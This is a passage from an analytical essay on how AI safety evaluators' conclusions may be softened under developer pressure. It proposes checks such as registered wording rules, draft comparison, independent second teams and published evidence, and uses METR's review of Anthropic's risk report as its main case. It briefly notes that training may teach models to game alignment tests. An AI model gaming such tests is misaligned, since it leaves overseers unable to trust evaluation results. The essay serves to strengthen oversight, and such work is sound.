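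Routine inspections can hide the fact that anyone reported. Suppose an inspector opens 15% of evaluation files at random each year, plus every file that a staff member has reported, and staff report 1% of files. An evaluator whose file the inspector opens can then calculate the chance that somebody reported it:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.15) ≈ 6%

Without random inspections, the chance would be 100%. The inspector would have to ask the same opening questions in every case, because going straight to test 7 would give Ana away. Waiting a few weeks would also help, but the misleading report would stay uncorrected in the meantime.

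### Lost access

A developer can respond to one employee's report by ending its work with the whole evaluator. The law would protect Ana's job, but she might have no models left to test, and her colleagues might blame her. This could deter the most conscientious staff from reporting, because they may believe that an evaluator with imperfect access does more good than one with none.

The EU Directive partly addresses this by extending its protection, where relevant, to organisations that the whistleblower works for, and by treating cancelling a contract as a possible form of retaliation. The proposal by Gitau and colleagues would have a similar effect in the United States. But a developer can let a contract expire without giving a reason, and an evaluator that receives free access has no lost fees to claim. A duty on all evaluators would help more, because a developer couldn't avoid it by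 switching to a less scrupulous evaluator. The developer could still choose not to invite any evaluators, however.

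## Detecting softened interpretation

An employee who reports a softened conclusion has less to show an official than one who can give the number and date of a missing test, because the report may contain all the evidence and the complaint is only about what that evidence means.

Anyone can find an omission by comparing the list of tests an evaluator ran with the list it reported. Softened interpretation is harder to detect because a conclusion is a judgment about what the evidence supports, and people can call it soft only by comparing it with another judgment. Independent experts often disagree about the same data, so a mild conclusion doesn't prove that somebody softened it.

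### Twenty-nine answers to one question

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues measured how much honest experts can disagree. They gave 29 teams, 61 researchers in all, the same football records and asked them whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams chose their own statistical methods and commented on one another's approaches before finishing.

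The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means that skin colour made no difference and 2 means that dark-skinned players had twice the odds of a red card. The ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The analysts' expertise, their earlier beliefs and their colleagues' ratings of the quality of each analysis explained little of the spread.

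No referee could cut off any of these teams' access to data because an answer was unwelcome. A reader who saw only one team's answer, whether 0.89 or 2.93, would have had no good reason to suspect bias.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows a similar spread within one organisation. Its estimates of how much faster benchmark scores were rising ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on what it assumed about the difficulty of the tasks. According to Brinsa, METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have published only the 1.1 estimate and defended every step of the calculation. METR published the whole range, which makes this kind of selection harder.

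Readers also judge a conclusion against what they expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Mowshowitz found METR's figure of about two unsurprising. A cautious sentence about a speed-up of 1.5 might seem alarmist to Greenblatt and soft to Mowshowitz.

### Spin in medical papers

Medical researchers have still managed to measure softening, by choosing trials whose results leave less room for argument. Erick Turner's team had done this with antidepressant trials that journals presented as positive although the FDA disagreed. In 2010 Isabelle Boutron and colleagues looked at medicine more widely. They started with 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and selected the 72 that had a clearly stated main outcome and showed no statistically significant benefit on it.

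They then looked for "spin", meaning any writing that presented the treatment as beneficial despite this result or distracted readers from it. Examples include emphasising a secondary outcome that had gone well, or treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments worked equally well. The team didn't judge whether the spin was deliberate.

They found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and 50% of the full papers, and in 18% of the titles. Many people read only the abstract, where spin was most common. An AI evaluator's summary and press release therefore need at least as much checking as the detailed chapters.

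Boutron's team later tested whether spin affects readers, in a randomised trial published in 2014. They rewrote abstracts of cancer trials to remove the spin, then sent either an original or a rewritten abstract to each of 300 clinicians who had published reports of cancer trials. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read a version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

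The effect is modest and the interval nearly reaches zero, but these readers were specialists. They also rated the trials with spin as slightly less rigorous, so some may have noticed a problem and been influenced anyway. Legislators and journalists reading about an AI model would probably be easier to mislead.

### Anthropic's public and private wording

The best example in AI is a developer's report that an evaluator checked. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version while investigating the speed of Anthropic's research. In that version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

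METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times from one leading indicator. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling the speed-up roughly double rather than less than double.

The wording matters because a factor of two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) says Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the safeguards that Anthropic plans to complete by then, including unusually ambitious security projects and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for problems. If the company is "not yet" at the threshold, it has more time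 to finish them.

Anthropic could defend its public sentence, since its best estimate was below two and it thought the true figure was probably lower still. But the sentence left out how close the judgment was. If Anthropic's private view were, for example, a bell curve centred on 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 37% chance that the true figure exceeded two, which readers could not infer from "not yet".

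Readers took the sentence at face value. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was going twice as fast. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the long report in detail, also understood Anthropic to think the acceleration was "just not quite 2x yet".

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed. A model can cross the threshold while its risk is still low, because Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning.

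METR made this criticism by comparing two texts Anthropic had written about the same models and showing that Anthropic expressed more doubt in one than in the other. This was much easier than settling a dispute about judgment, because METR didn't have to establish how fast Anthropic's research was really going.

METR published its review on November 5, almost 12 weeks after Benzinga's article, so the comparison came late. The week of METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. These statements don't prove that the August sentence was wrong, because that sentence concerned older models.

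METR had also criticised how Anthropic interpreted evidence in its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its models, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about risk. From the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. An evaluator can therefore agree that a model is safe and still show that a report's claims go beyond its evidence.

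### Claims that METR held back

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of this kind for one of METR's own reports. METR has acknowledged, however, that it left some unflattering claims about companies out of its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* because it considered them weak and marginal. It also said that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the project's design and smaller judgments, but added, "We stand by our claims and conclusions".

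METR may well have been right to drop each of those claims, but cuts that are reasonable individually can together tilt a report if the evaluator applies a stricter standard to criticism than to praise. For example, an evaluator might start with ten weak remarks in a company's favour and ten against. If it drops two of the favourable remarks and eight of the unfavourable ones, the published report will have eight compliments and two criticisms, even though each cut was justified.

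METR's explanation covers only unflattering claims, so readers can't tell whether METR held flattering ones to the same standard. An evaluator could apply one standard to both and publish how many of each it dropped. Those counts would reveal nothing dangerous and embarrass nobody in particular. METR's decision not to invite comparisons between the companies mostly helps whichever one would have looked worst.

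METR still deserves credit for the disclosure, because no outsider could have learned this from the report. It also called for clearer standards in future assessments on what the evaluator and the public should be told.

### A result near a threshold

An invented example illustrates how evaluators might catch or prevent softening. An evaluator wants to know whether a model helps amateurs grow a virus, and tests this with a harmless laboratory task as a substitute. Before the test, the evaluator registers that an increase of 20 percentage points in the success rate would be worrying. In the test, 14 of 40 people succeed with the model's help (35%), and 8 of 40 succeed without it (20%).

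The increase is 15 points, but the groups are small. Its standard error is

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.098

The 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 34 points, about 1.96 standard errors either side of 15. So the model may not help amateurs at all, or it may help them much more than the worrying amount.

The evaluator's draft concludes, "We cannot rule out an increase above our threshold." After the developer comments, the published report concludes, "We found no significant evidence that the model helps amateurs." The published conclusion is true in the statistical sense, because the confidence interval includes zero.

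### Fixing the conclusion in advance

If the evaluator had also registered what it would write for each possible result, readers could check the published sentence against the rule:

| 95% interval for the increase | Sentence the evaluator must publish |
|---|---|
| All below 20 points | "The increase is below our threshold." |
| Includes 20 points | "We cannot rule out an increase above our threshold." |
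| All above 20 points | "The increase is above our threshold." |

The interval runs from −4 to 34, so the rule requires the draft's wording. Any reader who has the interval can see that the evaluator broke the rule, even if they know nothing about viruses.

The choice of rule also affects the report's conclusion. If the evaluator had registered a rule that used only the best estimate, 15 points would count as below the threshold and the report would be reassuring. The evaluator should publish the rule before testing, so that critics can object while nobody knows whom it will favour.

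Small studies will usually produce the middle sentence, "we cannot rule out". With the same success rates, the evaluator would need about 600 people in each group for the whole interval to fall below 20 points. A reader who sees only that sentence can't tell whether the model looked dangerous or the study was too small, so the evaluator should publish the interval next to it.

Anthropic's case shows that a numerical threshold isn't enough. The company had one, but its public wording still left out the doubt about whether the company had crossed it. A rule must also specify the baseline for comparison. Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's November estimate used the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been relatively slow for Anthropic. Progress could therefore be twice as fast as METR's baseline without being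 twice as fast as Anthropic's. Cotra read METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, but a careful person could disagree with her because the baselines differ.

Ratings in words are even easier to soften if nobody defines the words. In August Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". It also revised its February rating to "low". Mowshowitz, who leaned towards "medium", pointed out that no strict definition seems to separate the three. Without one, a developer can ask for a milder word and nobody can show that it is wrong.

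### Comparing drafts

Software can compare the two versions of a report and flag that "cannot rule out" has become "no significant evidence". If the data stayed the same but the wording changed the day after the developer commented, an inspector has good reason to ask why. The developer may have had a fair point, since drafts can overstate results too, but the evaluator would have to give a reason for the change that someone else could assess.

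Evaluators' statements about such changes are hard to interpret without the drafts. For example, Jurkovic and colleagues said that they had changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. That may well be true, but the evaluator in the invented example could say the same, because it changed only a few words and none of the numbers. Publishing both versions of every sentence that states a conclusion would remove the doubt.

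The comparison also has to start early enough. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, both organisations revised their documents several times. If an evaluator commits only to the last of several drafts, the comparison will miss anything the evaluator softened before then.

### A second team that hasn't seen the first conclusion

The evaluator could give the data, the grading and the registered plan to a second team, which would choose from the same list of possible sentences. The second team wouldn't see the first team's conclusion or the developer's comments. Ideally, it also wouldn't know which company made the model.

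If the second team chose "cannot rule out", readers would learn that the published sentence was milder than the second team's. That alone would be weak evidence because, as the football study suggests, the teams might just disagree. Five separate teams would be more informative. If experts were evenly split between the two sentences, the chance that all five teams would choose the stronger one is 1 in 32. If all five did choose it, that would suggest that the evaluator had published a minority view, but not that it had done so to please the developer.

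A second team may be more useful for finding a pattern across many reports. If the evaluator is no more lenient than the second team, it should be the milder of the two in about half of the reports on which they differ. The chance of its being milder in at least nine out of ten would be

(10 + 1) ÷ 2^10 = 11 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 1%

Nobody would have to prove that any one conclusion was wrong. But even METR produces only a few evaluation reports a year, so such a pattern could take years to appear. The teams could speed this up by comparing several conclusions in each report, although these aren't fully independent.

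METR used a milder check in its November assessment. According to Bot Mutiny, a colleague without a conflict of interest reviewed the work of the team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic and later declined its offer. Such a review is useful, but people who start from a colleague's conclusion tend to stay close to it, whereas a second team that has to write its own conclusion wouldn't start from one.

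Some evidence is hard to pass on without interpreting it. For instance, if a second team read only METR's notes on its interviews at Anthropic, it would see only what the interviewers chose to write down. Recordings or full transcripts would be better, but companies may be reluctant to allow them, and staff may speak less freely if they are recorded.

### Publishing disagreements

If one of the evaluator's four staff disagreed with "no significant evidence", the report could include a short dissent: "The result is compatible with an increase well above our threshold, so I would not describe it as reassuring." A dissent takes little effort to write and shows readers that the conclusion is contested. The US biosecurity board did this on a larger scale in the bird flu case, when it published its vote and the reasons on both sides.

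METR attributed its main estimate for Anthropic to "most" of its team, which is an honest sign of disagreement. But readers can't tell from this whether the others favoured a higher or lower figure, or what persuaded them. Each member could give a range before the team discussed the evidence, and the report could print all the ranges without names.

Dissents depend on people being willing to disagree. In a team of four, colleagues would easily guess who wrote an anonymous dissent, and someone who hoped for a job at the developer might keep quiet. The absence of a dissent is therefore weak evidence that everyone agreed. But unlike the other methods, dissents can reveal softening that began before the first draft, if a staff member objected to it.

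### Letting readers judge

The evaluator can also publish enough evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions. In the invented example, readers would need only the number of successes in each group (14 and 8) and the size of each group (40 people). Anyone who knows basic statistics could then calculate the interval and see that "no significant evidence" was too reassuring. An attacker could learn from these totals that the model may help, but not how to use it.

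In September 2026, Cotra argued for this approach, which she calls "evidence transparency". She wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but Cotra thinks they shouldn't have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions.

She gives three reasons. Companies would learn how their rivals handle practical safety problems, which legal and social barriers make hard to discuss in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from faster AI but would share the harm of a catastrophe, could help set safety standards. Outsiders could also tell which evaluators were competent and tough, so a company couldn't as easily get away with hiring a friendly one. This last reason is the most relevant to softening, because an evaluator has less to gain from a mild conclusion if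 readers can see that the evidence contradicts it.

Cotra's example is METR's investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra thought a careful reader would interpret the evidence about as well as she did.

METR's November assessment fell much further short of this because of Anthropic's redactions. The redacted evidence that METR found open to several interpretations would have helped readers most, because METR's judgment mattered most there. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on that judgment "much more than would be ideal".

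Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, shows what a reader can do with the public part. She went further than METR's headline by calculating how much AI would have to help individual researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Because progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, she estimated that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research labour would have to grow by the square of that figure, about four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she suggested roughly ten times.

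Readers can dispute each of these steps because she published them. But they can't do the same for METR's view that AI caused most of the recent speed-up, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, as Cotra notes.

Publishing evidence carries a greater risk of leaks than the other methods. Transcripts that show why a model's help was useful could also help an attacker. A registered rule reveals little, and a second team can work in private, though every new reader adds some risk. The evaluator could therefore publish totals and intervals, and share the dangerous transcripts only with a second team that has clearance.

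### Rules that misfire

A rule written in advance can give the wrong answer when a new kind of evidence appears. An evaluator might promise to report that progress is slowing if a model's benchmark scores rise more slowly than before. But METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models are nearing the highest possible score. Scores would rise more slowly even if the models were improving as fast as ever, and the evaluator would have to give a false reassurance that progress was slowing.

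Developers can also train models in ways that improve their test scores without making them safer. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game alignment tests, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If it has, a rule based on those scores would produce a reassuring conclusion that the evaluator had good reason to doubt.

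The evaluator should therefore be free to depart from its rule, as long as it first publishes the sentence the rule required. It could write, "Our rule gives 'progress is slowing'. We think this is wrong, because the models are close to the maximum score on most of the tests." It should also disclose whether the developer suggested the departure. A reader can then judge the reason and count how often departures favour the developer.

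Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He wants them to honour thresholds even then, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to dismiss a warning. But he accepts that developers should sometimes relax their rules if they have good evidence, since otherwise nobody would dare to set strict ones. Similarly, evaluators will write vague rules if they can never depart from them.

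### Caution before the first draft

An evaluator that expects a developer to object may soften its wording in its first draft. Comparing drafts would not reveal this, because every version would be equally mild. The risk of losing access, which METR has acknowledged when discussing redactions, could also influence how METR words a conclusion, even if nobody there intends it.

A registered rule helps because the evaluator chooses the sentences before it knows whether they will offend anyone, though it could still choose a lenient rule. A second team helps only if it doesn't share the first team's reasons for caution. Another evaluator that depended on the same developer for access might be just as mild, and the two would agree because of that dependence rather than the evidence. Statisticians or virologists who never work with AI companies would be better judges of the invented trial. They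 would know less about AI models, but they wouldn't need to know much to interpret four numbers.

Evaluators may also be too harsh. An organisation that critics accuse of being friendly with developers could choose alarming words to prove its independence, or because frightening findings attract attention and donations. In the invented example, "The model gives amateurs dangerous help" would be as misleading as "no significant evidence", since the interval includes zero. The second team should therefore count conclusions that are too strong as well as those that are too mild. Developers would have more reason to accept a check that could also protect them from unfair criticism.
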